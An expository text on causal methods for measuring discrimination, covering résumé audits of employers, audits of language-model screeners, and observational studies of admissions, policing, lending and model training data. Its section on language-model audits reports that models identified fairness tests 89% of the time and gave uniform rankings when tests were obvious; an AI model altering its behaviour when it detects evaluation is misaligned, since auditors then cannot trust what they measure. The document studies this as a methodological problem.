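In the Boston and Chicago experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers called back more often when the address was in a wealthier, better educated or Whiter neighbourhood. If race affects where people live, some of its total effect on hiring comes through addresses. The name gap leaves out this part of the effect because both groups of names had the same mix of addresses. Yu and colleagues designed PopResume to keep links like the one between race and address.

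The measured effect also depends on P*(x), the auditor's own mix of applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 2.3 percentage points among lower-quality résumés and 4.1 among higher-quality ones, and they sent about as many of each, which gives an average of 3.2. If only a fifth of real applicants had résumés of the higher quality, the average for them would be 2.7. (The two gaps differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the difference between them may be due to chance.)

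The mix of real applicants matters less. An employer who ignores race and interviews everyone above some standard would treat the two groups of fictitious applicants alike, whoever else had applied. But an employer who wants interviewees to match the racial mix of the population would call back a smaller share of Black applicants if Black people were over-represented among those who applied. Bertrand and Mullainathan think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the gap was just as large for managerial jobs, for which relatively few Black people apply.

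### Why auditors send equal numbers

The auditor chooses how many applications carry each kind of name, and since the effect doesn't depend on that choice, the auditor can choose whatever gives the most precise estimate. Suppose there are n applications, a share p of them signals the protected attribute, and the outcome has variance s² in both groups. The average outcome then has a variance of s²/(np) in one group and s²/(n(1 − p)) in the other. For independent averages, the variance of the difference is the sum:

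s²/(np) + s²/(n(1 − p)) = s²/(n p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where the variance is 4s²/n. At p = 0.01 it is about 101s²/n. An auditor who made 1% of the applicants believers, to match a town's population, would therefore need about 25 times as many applications for the same variance as one who made half of them believers.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, if one treats the callbacks as independent. With Black-sounding names on only 1% of the same 4,870 résumés, there would have been 49 of them, and the standard error would have been about 3.5 points, which is more than the gap itself. To regain the original precision they would have had to send about 101,000 résumés. (This is 21 times as many rather than 25, because callbacks vary less in the group that receives fewer of them.)

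An auditor who reported a correlation could not freely choose the share of résumés with Black-sounding names, because putting those names on only 1% of the résumés would have shrunk the correlation from about −0.06 to about −0.01.

The auditor has to avoid sending so many applications that they change the employer's behaviour. Two Black-sounding names among five applications might alter how an employer treats the next one. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent at most four résumés per advertisement and believe, partly from anecdotal reports, that firms typically received many hundreds.

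### Callbacks from human employers

The largest recent benchmark is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Kline, Rose and Walters. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, at up to 125 locations per company. For most jobs, they sent eight applications in pairs, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair.

| | Applications | White names | Black names | Difference | Ratio |
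|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 4,870 | 9.65% | 6.45% | −3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 83,643 | 25.1% | 23.0% | −2.1 points | 0.92 |

Both gaps are far larger than chance would explain. In percentage points, the second gap is about two thirds the size of the first, but a Black-sounding name reduced callbacks by a third in the first experiment and by only a twelfth in the second. Kline and colleagues say the proportional gap was small because employers contacted their applicants at a high overall rate. The two experiments covered different jobs and different kinds of employer, so we can't tell from them whether discrimination declined in the years between.

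Kline and colleagues sent about 1,000 applications to most companies, so they could also compare employers. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should wrongly include no more than about one company.

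In the results for sex, opposite effects cancelled out. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, so an auditor with only the overall figure would have found no discrimination. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap between the sexes varied more across companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

### Audits of language models

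Auditors can run the same experiment on an AI screener at very low cost. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name. The models had to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, four for each of 6,006 real job postings.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 of its pairs. It chose the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, about the same as the human gap that Kline and colleagues found. (Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger than the human one, but they use a figure of 1.6 points for the human gap instead of the headline 2.1.)

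Of the thirteen models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and most later models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods overcorrected the earlier bias. They did not test this explanation, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a reversal after that year. Age also doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Of two Meta models from 2024, the smaller had a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names and the larger had almost none.

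In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the result depends on how the model is asked to judge applicants. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting data, then sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They did not find this reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models shortlisted about 56% of job applicants, and the confidence interval for the racial gap was within half a percentage point of zero.

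In their estimates, a candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as the name, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it mattered more. Candidates whom the auditor listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a similar pattern with four models and six ways of asking. When a model had to choose between two résumés, the choice depended on which came first, but names, including Indian surnames that signal caste, made little or no difference.

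US doctors give less pain treatment to patients from racial minorities, and models may have learned this disparity. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on descriptions of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name, and compared each version with one describing a White man with the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. A few differences were significant under a milder correction within a single model, and all of them favoured Black patients.

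A lack of significant differences is informative only if the study could have detected differences that matter. On 50 cases written by a clinician, Young and Matthews could rule out differences of more than half a point on a ten-point scale of pain severity. Their evidence on opioids is weaker. On the same cases, the smallest difference they could rule out for every model was about 16 percentage points in the rate of offering an opioid, and a disparity that large would matter a great deal to patients. They also did not preregister their analyses. The study needs repeating with more cases and a plan fixed in advance.

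An average can also hide unstable treatment of individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write 982,656 résumé summaries for recruiters, changing only the applicant's name. The factual sentences barely changed, but the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied more, mostly in rare, extreme cases and especially in the open-source models. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation affected its decisions without consistently favouring any group. An applicant could therefore lose a job because of their name even if Δ were close to zero.

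### What else does a name convey?

A name can signal social class as well as race. In the Massachusetts records, 92% of White girls with one of the White names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 61% of Black girls with one of the Black names. Among all White and Black girls, the figures were 84% and 70%. The chosen names therefore widened the gap in mothers' education from about 14 percentage points to 31.

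Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that, within each race, employers who cared about class should have preferred names whose bearers tend to have better-educated mothers. They found the opposite tendency in all four combinations of race and sex, though it was never statistically significant. With eight or nine names per group, this is weak evidence. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names per group and many more applications, and could not detect any differences between names of the same race and sex.

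Neither test fully answers the objection, because comparing the Black names with one another would not reveal a signal they all share. If employers assume that Black applicants come from poorer families, they are still treating people differently by race. If they react to this style of name instead, the audit overstates the penalty for Black applicants who are called Emily or Greg. The experiment shows that the name changed the decision, but the auditor needs a further argument to attribute the whole change to race.

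Some employers may also overlook the signal, which would make the measured gap too small. If one in five did not notice the names or did not connect them with race, an overall gap of 3.2 points would mean a gap of 4.0 points among the others.

Using several names per group reduces the risk that a single name will skew the result. In one part of the pain study, where only names signalled identity, the model gemma3 gave every other group slightly higher pain ratings than White men. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker. Other patients' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

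### Are the applicants believable?

If employers recognized the fictitious applications as fake, their reactions would reveal little about how they treat real people. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted 24% of the fictitious applicants within 30 days, nearly three times the rate in the earlier experiment, which is good evidence that recruiters took the applications seriously. The result covers only the first stage of hiring, since a fictitious applicant can't attend an interview. The experiments also miss jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

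The purpose of an experiment is harder to hide from language models. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, and later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equally every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so the equal rankings don't establish that the models are fair or show how they would rank candidates who differ.

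Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the test. They put applications of different quality in each list and arranged the lists so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. Only 2% of the models' descriptions then mentioned a fairness test. The comparison still measures an interventional effect because names and quality are unrelated across the whole set of lists, even though they are related within a single list.

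### Prompts, order and chance

Language models are sensitive to wording and layout, so an audit's result may depend on the prompt as well as the model. In causal terms, the prompt is part of the mechanism that produces the decision. Changing the prompt may change the effect, so an audit result applies only to one model with one set of instructions and settings. Models can also differ greatly from one another. In the pain study, the share of responses that recommended the high opioid dose for the same White male patients ranged from 6% to 93% across models. An employer or hospital should therefore audit the system it uses.

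Sensitivity to order doesn't bias the comparison if the auditor assigns positions at random or balances them. Each group then appears first equally often, and the advantage of being first cancels out. If White names always came first, the same advantage would look like racial bias.

An imbalance between the groups can easily produce a false result. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of their hiring test with reworded instructions, and applications with Black names seemed to be rated 0.32 points lower. But the groups in that smaller sample had different applications, and those with Black names had also received lower ratings under the original wording. Quality had become a common cause of the comparison group and the rating. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording was only −0.01.

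Models also change their answers by chance, so a count of changed answers means little without a baseline for how often this happens. In one test, Young and Matthews found that ministral-3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in 18.8% of comparisons between a White man and another patient. Its decision also changed in 17.1% of cases when they sent the identical prompt again with a different random seed.

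### When employers are less sure about one group

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more fundamental objection in 1993. Neumark explains it in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), using a model of an employer who interviews applicants above a certain standard. Part of an applicant's productivity is visible on the résumé, and part, such as motivation, is hidden. Suppose both parts have the same average in the two groups, but the hidden part varies more among White applicants.

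If the auditor sends weak résumés, only applicants with exceptional hidden qualities would meet the standard. They are more common among White applicants, whose hidden qualities vary more in this example, so the employer prefers White applicants. If the auditor sends strong résumés, only applicants with very poor hidden qualities would fall short. They are also more common among White applicants, so the employer prefers Black applicants.

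Let b be the value of the qualifications on the résumé, c the standard, and γ a penalty for being Black, which is negative if the employer discriminates in this sense. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the hidden part among Black and White applicants. If the hidden part has a normal distribution, the callback rates are

Black names: Φ((b + γ − c)/σ₁),

White names: Φ((b − c)/σ₀),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With γ = 0, σ₁ = 1 and σ₀ = 1.25, the results are as follows.

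| | White names | Black names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak résumés (b − c = −1) | 21.2% | 15.9% | −5.3 points |
| Strong résumés (b − c = +1) | 78.8% | 84.1% | +5.3 points |

This model has no racial penalty, but an auditor would find a gap, and its direction would depend on which résumés they sent.

Neumark's remedy is to send résumés of varying quality and compare how strongly callbacks respond to quality in each group. In the table, moving from a weak to a strong résumé raises the number inside Φ by 1.6 for White names and by 2 for Black names. If the employer values qualifications equally in both groups, the hidden part varies 2/1.6 = 1.25 times as much among White applicants. After adjusting for this difference, the auditor finds that γ is zero.

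In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied this correction to the ten existing experiments that had suitable data. All four experiments on rental housing still showed discrimination. In the six hiring experiments, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

An estimate can lose significance because the correction makes it less precise, so the loss doesn't mean that half of the hiring discrimination was an illusion. The correction also assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suggest, though not conclusively, that better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants. Under the method, this would count as greater hidden variation among Black applicants, but employers may instead pay less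 attention to their credentials, which would itself be a form of discrimination.

The objection matters most to researchers who want to estimate γ, the penalty that remains after accounting for the employer's beliefs about hidden qualities. The audit still measures the effect of a name on callbacks. In the example, the employer rejects some weak applications with Black names that would have succeeded with White ones. Neumark notes that US law forbids employers to rely on assumed racial differences in the average of a hidden quality, and the same reasoning seems to apply to assumed differences in its spread.

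The objection does show that a gap at one level of qualifications may not hold at another. An auditor should therefore test applications across the range that real applicants send and report the gap at each level. This is difficult with human employers, because an auditor can send only a few fictitious applications to each vacancy, but it is easy with a language model.

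## Can the effect be estimated from records of past decisions?

Auditors can't test police officers with fictitious suspects, and fictitious mortgage applicants are hard to use because lenders check income and credit history. For decisions like these, auditors usually rely on records of past cases. To estimate Δ, they need records that include every common cause of the attribute and the decision, and people from both groups at every value of those causes. Discrimination also must not have already determined who is in the records. The base rate doesn't change Δ, but it strongly affects how precisely auditors can estimate it.

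### The adjustment formula

The calculation behind the hiring table in the first section is called the adjustment formula. To apply it to records, the auditor sorts the records into cells by their value of Z. In each cell, the auditor subtracts the comparison group's rate of favourable decisions from the other group's rate, then averages these differences across cells, weighting each by the cell's share of all the records. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loan applications, and regularity of income is the only common cause of religion and approval.

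| | Believers (A=1) | Non-believers (A=0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income (60% of applicants) | 28 approved of 40 (70%) | 448 approved of 560 (80%) | −10 points |
| Irregular income (40% of applicants) | 18 approved of 60 (30%) | 170 approved of 340 (50%) | −20 points |
| All | 46 approved of 100 (46%) | 618 approved of 900 (69%) | −23 points |

The effect is Δ = 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × (−0.20) = −0.14. The other 9 points of the gap arise because fewer believers have a regular income.

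This calculation uses non-believers with a regular income to estimate how the bank would have treated believers with a regular income if they had not been believers. That is reasonable only if the two groups do not differ in anything else that matters to the bank. If the bank also looks at savings, and believers have less saved at the same income, then part of the 14 points is due to savings. Nobody can tell from the file alone whether such a variable is missing. Adjusting for every available variable does not solve the problem, because Z must leave out anything that the attribute helps determine, such as the family relationship that Berarducci and colleagues treated as a common cause.

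The second condition is overlap (also called positivity), which an auditor can check by counting the people in each cell. The third concerns who applies in the first place. Suppose branch staff discourage believers with weak finances from applying but encourage similar non-believers. The believers on file are then financially stronger than non-believers with the same kind of income, and the 14 points understate how much the bank marks believers down.

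### Small groups and wide intervals

If fewer believers apply from each income level, and non-believers with the same kind of income take their place, Δ stays at −0.14. The precision of the estimate does not. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, give its standard error as the square root of

Σ_z P(z)² [r₁(z)(1 − r₁(z)) / n₁(z) + r₀(z)(1 − r₀(z)) / n₀(z)],

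where r₁(z) and r₀(z) are the two groups' approval rates in a cell, and n₁(z) and n₀(z) are the numbers of people behind those rates. On average, n₁(z) equals the total number of records times P(z) P(A=1 | z). So the factor that the intervention removed from Δ comes back in the standard error, and it comes back in a denominator. With 1,000 applicants and the bank's approval rates, an auditor could expect the following.

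| Base rate | Believers with regular / irregular income | Δ | Standard error | 95% interval around −14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 / 300 | −14 points | 3.2 points | −20 to −8 |
| 10% | 40 / 60 | −14 points | 5.2 points | −24 to −4 |
| 1% | 4 / 6 | −14 points | 15.7 points | −45 to +17 |

(With four people in a cell, the formula is only a rough guide.) In the last row, the auditor couldn't rule out that the bank favours believers. In a correspondence audit, they could fix this by sending equal numbers of applications from each group, following the variance formula in the previous section, but they can't choose the group sizes in past records.

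Overlap is also harder to achieve when there are more common causes. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 cells. With 1,000 applicants and a base rate of 1%, at most ten cells can contain a believer, and the formula is undefined for the rest. The auditor can drop the cells that contain only one group, but the result then describes only the people who remain, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that the effect for them may differ substantially from the effect for all applicants. The usual alternative is a regression, which fills the empty cells by assuming that the effects of the variables follow a simple pattern. The estimate for believers with an unusual history may then depend entirely on that assumption.

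### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known records in this field come from the University of California, Berkeley, which is also the setting of the invented admissions model in the first section. In the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied to its 101 graduate departments, and the university admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the statistician Peter Bickel and two co-authors examined the case in 1975 and found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and the three concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

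Their comparison was about the direct effect. Sex and admission plausibly have no common cause, at least if we ignore selection in who applied, so Δ needs no adjustment and equals the gap of −9.6 points. Department is a mediator, so an auditor who adjusts for it as if it were a common cause removes the part of the effect that passes through the choice of department.

The statistician William Kruskal, in an exchange with Bickel, pointed out that the comparison has a weakness even as an estimate of the direct effect. An unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, may affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Men and women who choose the same department may then differ in preparation, as at the invented College II in the fourth section, so equal admission rates could hide unequal standards.

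Bhadane and colleagues allow for such hidden causes and ask whether the data could still reveal a direct effect. They use a set of inequalities that Pearl published in 1995 for instrumental variables, which are variables that affect an outcome only through some other variable. If sex has no direct effect on admission, it is an instrumental variable, because it then affects admission only through department. With A for sex, M for department and D for admission, every department m must satisfy

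max_a P(M=m, D=1 | A=a) + max_a P(M=m, D=0 | A=a) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose no department considers sex. Each department would then give a particular applicant the same answer whether they were a man or a woman. The women who applied to a department and got in are people it would admit, and the men who applied and failed are people it would reject. Nobody can be in both groups, so if men and women have the same mix of hidden traits, as the model assumes, the share of all women who are in the first group and the share of all men who are in the second can't add up to more than 1. A larger sum would prove that sex has a direct effect in at least one department.

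The researchers applied this test to the public data on Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities that fitted the counts, and none violated the inequalities. They concluded that the fairness of the departments is "undecidable", because the data can be explained with or without a direct effect.

That conclusion is right, but the test could hardly have come out differently. The left side of the inequality can't exceed the share of women who applied to the department plus the share of men who did. This total is largest for department C, where 32% of the women and 12% of the men applied, so the left side couldn't have exceeded 0.44 for any of the six departments. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted every man and rejected every woman.

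Bhadane and colleagues also give a range for the direct effect within a department, from

P(D=1, M=m | A=1) + P(D=0, M=m | A=0) − 1

to

1 − P(D=0, M=m | A=1) − P(D=1, M=m | A=0).

Department C admitted 202 of 593 women (34%) and 120 of 325 men (37%). If we assume nothing about hidden causes, being a woman could have changed an applicant's chance of admission there by anything from −81 to +74 percentage points. The ranges for the other five departments are wider. Records of how well prepared the applicants were would help far more than a better statistical test.

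### When discrimination decides who is in the file

Police records include the people officers stopped, but not those they saw and let pass. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that this omission can hide discrimination even if officers encounter Black and white civilians in the same circumstances. Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians behaving in the same ways. They stop everyone who commits a serious offence, but stop people for minor reasons only if they are Black.

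| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious offences | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 50 | 40 |
| Stops for minor reasons | 300 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 30 | 0 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 40% |
| Force per person seen | 8% | 4% |

Here, officers use force on Black civilians twice as often as on white civilians, and more often even for the same serious offences. Yet an analyst who compares force per stop would find a higher rate for white civilians and conclude that the police are biased against them, because the many minor stops of Black civilians lower their rate. Recording the reason for each stop would help, but Knox and colleagues doubt that any file records an officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which affects both the stop and the use of force.

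Their correction starts from the share of stops of Black civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Call this share ρ, and let r₁ and r₀ be the rates of force per stop for Black and white civilians. If the stopped Black civilians had been white, officers would have let the share ρ go and used force on the others at the rate r₀. The effect among stopped Black civilians is therefore

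r₁ − (1 − ρ) r₀.

In the example, ρ is 0.75 and the effect is 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.40 = +0.10. So 40 of the 80 uses of force would not have happened to white people. The usual comparison uses the same formula with ρ = 0, which assumes that officers never discriminate in whom they stop.

The police file contains r₁ and r₀ but not ρ. For New York, where police recorded about five million stops between 2003 and 2013, Knox and colleagues took ρ from earlier research. One study implied that differences in past arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians. Another found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of stops of Black people, which implies a ρ of at least 0.34 under their assumptions. Using the values from the first study, they estimate that 39% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, compared with 10%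 if ρ = 0. The same change in ρ raises the estimated number of discriminatory handcuffings from about 10,000 to about 56,000.

In a *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox and colleagues reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in a table of results for Black civilians. They say the correction changes the numbers slightly but not the conclusions. The larger uncertainty is whether 0.32 is right, since it also comes from police records. Knox and colleagues consider 0.32 conservative, because earlier discrimination may have inflated the arrest rates that the study used as a benchmark. They also assume that race is as good as random given the recorded circumstances of an encounter. This assumption is the first condition for the adjustment formula, so their method corrects for selection but not for missing common causes.

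With more data, an auditor would not need to borrow ρ. If highway cameras counted all the drivers whom officers could have stopped, the auditor could multiply each group's rate of force per stop by its rate of stops per driver, then subtract one product from the other. In the example, that gives 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, the correct difference per person seen.

### When someone else decides next

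Gaebler and colleagues reply that biased selection does not necessarily invalidate a study of a later decision by a different person. Suppose a prosecutor reads a file about someone the police have already arrested. The auditor can ask how the prosecutor would have decided if the same file had described a person of another race. The arrest came before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so the prosecutor's perception of race could not have affected the arrest. To estimate this narrower effect, the auditor needs only the information that influenced the prosecutor, not everything that influenced the police.

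A test of the argument used simulated data in which officers discriminated in making arrests and also wrote biased reports. When the analysis included everything the simulated prosecutors saw, the 95% intervals contained the true effect in 94 to 96% of datasets. When it left out the officer's report, the intervals contained the true effect in 1 to 30% of datasets.

The researchers then studied felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment for the alleged offences, criminal history and other details, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white arrestees, with an interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 higher. The rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for similar women. The records lacked some of the information prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence. A missing variable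 as influential as criminal history could not have reversed either result, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have reversed the result for race. The data are therefore decent evidence against a large racial effect in charging, but they don't reliably show the direction of a small one.

The effect can also be small at the charging stage but large over the whole process. In the same county, prosecutors charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly the same rate, yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of residents. If the police arrest Black people more readily, or describe them more harshly, a prosecutor who treats identical files identically still passes that discrimination on. Gaebler and colleagues accept this, and also that the use of force remains hard to study, because the officer who makes the stop is usually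 the one who uses the force. Their reply successfully defends studies of charging decisions, but not the police studies that Knox and colleagues criticise.

### Mortgage applications in New York

Lending records raise all of these problems together. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) analysed 89,465 applications for home loans in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants. The study treats the neighbourhood's income level and racial make-up as common causes, and treats income, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and credit score as mediators.

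| Effect of being Black on the denial rate | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +7.9 points | not reported |
| Direct | +1.9 points | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect, through the four mediators | +6.1 points | 4.1 to 8.0 |

The largest indirect part, 2.4 points, passes through the debt-to-income ratio. Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the effect reflects financial inequality and that the rest is a lower bound on direct discrimination.

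The direct estimate is fragile. Its interval almost reaches zero, partly because there are twelve white applicants for every Black one. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, this imbalance makes the interval about 1.9 times as wide as it would be with the same total number of applicants split equally. A hidden variable could reduce the estimate to zero if it were associated with race and with denial by a risk ratio of 1.68 each. Risk ratios of about 1.1 would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

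The argument for the method also has a gap. Rajamanickam says that the method allows for unmeasured causes of both the mediators and the decision, such as inherited wealth. But the proof treats the denial rate observed among people with a given debt ratio as the rate that would result from giving everyone that ratio. If people with low debt ratios also tend to have wealthy parents, and lenders take family wealth into account, the two rates differ. The method therefore has to assume that there are no such unmeasured causes, and without that assumption the 1.9 points need not be a lower bound.

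The credit scores are also a problem, because the public data don't include them. The study inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lender's stated reasons for denied ones, so one of the supposed causes of the decision is partly derived from the decision itself. If a lender denied someone a loan because of their race and gave poor credit as the reason, the analysis could count that denial as an effect of credit.

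The estimate of the direct effect also depends on how the study classifies the neighbourhood variables. Race may influence where people can live, in which case neighbourhood is a mediator, and Rajamanickam expects that treating it as one would lower the direct effect. The data also cover only applications that ended in a loan or a denial, so they omit people whom a lender discouraged from applying. The study is good evidence that Black applicants had weaker finances on paper and that this accounts for much of the gap, but it doesn't establish how much direct discrimination there was.

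### Ranges instead of single estimates

An auditor who doubts the assumptions can drop some of them and report every value of the effect that remains possible. Statisticians call this partial identification. In its simplest form it needs no assumption about common causes at all. The bank in the first table approved 46 of 100 believers. Nobody knows how it would have treated the other 900 applicants as believers, so the approval rate under do(A=1) could be anything from 46 to 946 per 1,000. Under do(A=0), only the 100 believers are in doubt, so that rate lies between 618 and 718. Hence

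0.046 − 0.718 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.946 − 0.618,

or −0.67 ≤ Δ ≤ +0.33.

The unknown part is 1 − p for the first rate and p for the second, so a range of this kind has a width of 1 whatever the base rate. It also always includes zero, so it cannot establish discrimination without further assumptions.

Adding assumptions narrows the range. Knox and colleagues do not assume that force is equally common in discriminatory and other stops, so the average effect over all stops remains uncertain even when ρ is known. If ρ is 0.35, being Hispanic rather than white led to between 79 and 88 additional uses of force per 1,000 stops, whereas the usual comparison gives 15. That range is narrow enough to be useful if one accepts the value of ρ.

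*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) automates the method for any effect of this kind. Its algorithm takes a causal graph, which may include hidden common causes, and draws thousands of complete models that fit both the graph and the data. It calculates the effect in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Where the data can't distinguish between models, this range depends partly on each model's prior probability, so it can be narrower than the full range of possible values.

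They applied it to COMPAS, the risk score from the first section, and asked what affects the chance of a score above 5. For defendants over 30, being under 30 instead would directly raise that chance by between 3 and 45 percentage points. The range is wide, but it is entirely positive, so the direction of the effect is clear. For the spurious part of the age gap, the range runs from −26 to +32 points, which leaves even the direction unknown.

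The result for race looks much more precise, but the direct and indirect effects were set to zero by the causal graph, not estimated. African-American defendants were about 25 points more likely than others to get a high score, and Rho and colleagues put the spurious part of that gap at 23 to 28 points. An algorithm that infers graphs from data, together with the researchers' own restrictions, had produced a graph with no causal path from race to the score, so the whole gap had to be spurious. Earlier in the paper, they give an example in which race affects a person's criminal record, because judges may treat the same act more strictly. If the graph for COMPAS had included that path, some of the 25 points could have been an indirect effect of race.

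## When does group size change the decisions themselves?

The proof that Δ ignores the base rate assumes that the decision rule stays the same as the group grows or shrinks, but group size sometimes changes the rule. A model may learn a different rule if its training data contain few believers, and an employer may misjudge believers because it has hired only a few. A college with a fixed number of places has to move its cutoff when the mix of applicants changes. Across a whole labour market, believers' wages may depend on whether there are enough unprejudiced employers to hire them all.

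### Training share and deployment share

A screening model has two base rates: the share of believers in the records it learned from (the training share) and their share among the people it now scores (the deployment share). Once training is over, the model gives an application the same score whoever else applies, so a change in the deployment share alone does not change Δ. The training share can affect Δ because it influenced which rule the model learned.

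Suppose a firm trains a model to predict job performance using only whether the applicant has taken a career break. Half of believers have taken one, often for religious service, and a tenth of non-believers have. Believers average 70 on performance with or without a break. Non-believers average 70 without a break and 50 with one. Religion isn't an input to the model, so its prediction for anyone with a break is the average performance of everyone with a break in the training data.

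| Training share | Believers among people with breaks | Prediction after a break | Effect of belief on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 66.7 | −1.3 |
| 10% | 36% | 57.1 | −5.1 |
| 1% | 5% | 51.0 | −7.6 |

The last column is the points the model deducts for a break, multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the groups in how often people take one. With few believers in the data, the model learns what a break predicts for non-believers and applies it to everyone. The effect then stays at −7.6 even if the firm moves to a town where half the applicants are believers. If the model had religion as an input, it could learn a separate prediction for each group, and the share of believers in the training data would affect only how precise those predictions were.

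Real models respond to the training share less consistently. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) first trained models on random parts of three real datasets: chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments. For each way of dividing the data, such as by age or by type of image, they then made eleven training sets of equal size, in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They retrained the model's last layer on each set and tested all the results on the same data, so only the training share varied. In Brzezinski and colleagues' census experiment, by contrast, the training and test data came from the same sample, so both shares changed together.

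The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all of the further training images showed older patients or none did. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none from that source. Groups that were rare in the original data, or for which the original model did badly, didn't reliably gain from a larger share of the further training images.

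A better predictor was how differently the original model represented the two groups internally. Suppose that, among cases with the same correct answer, the probability of any set of internal representations differs between the groups by at most ε. Alloula and colleagues proved that if two models use those representations but have different training shares, their accuracies for a group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. If the model represents men's and women's X-rays in nearly the same way, what it learns from men's X-rays also applies to women's. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or angle of view raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

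These results are reassuring about demographic groups in medical images, but they concern accuracy, which can stay the same while Δ changes. A model that wrongly rejects ten believers and wrongly accepts ten other believers is as accurate as one that wrongly rejects twenty, but it hires twenty more believers. The original models' training data also included every group, so a share of 0% in the further training doesn't show how a model treats a group missing from all its training data. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the effects of the training share were up to ten times as strong.

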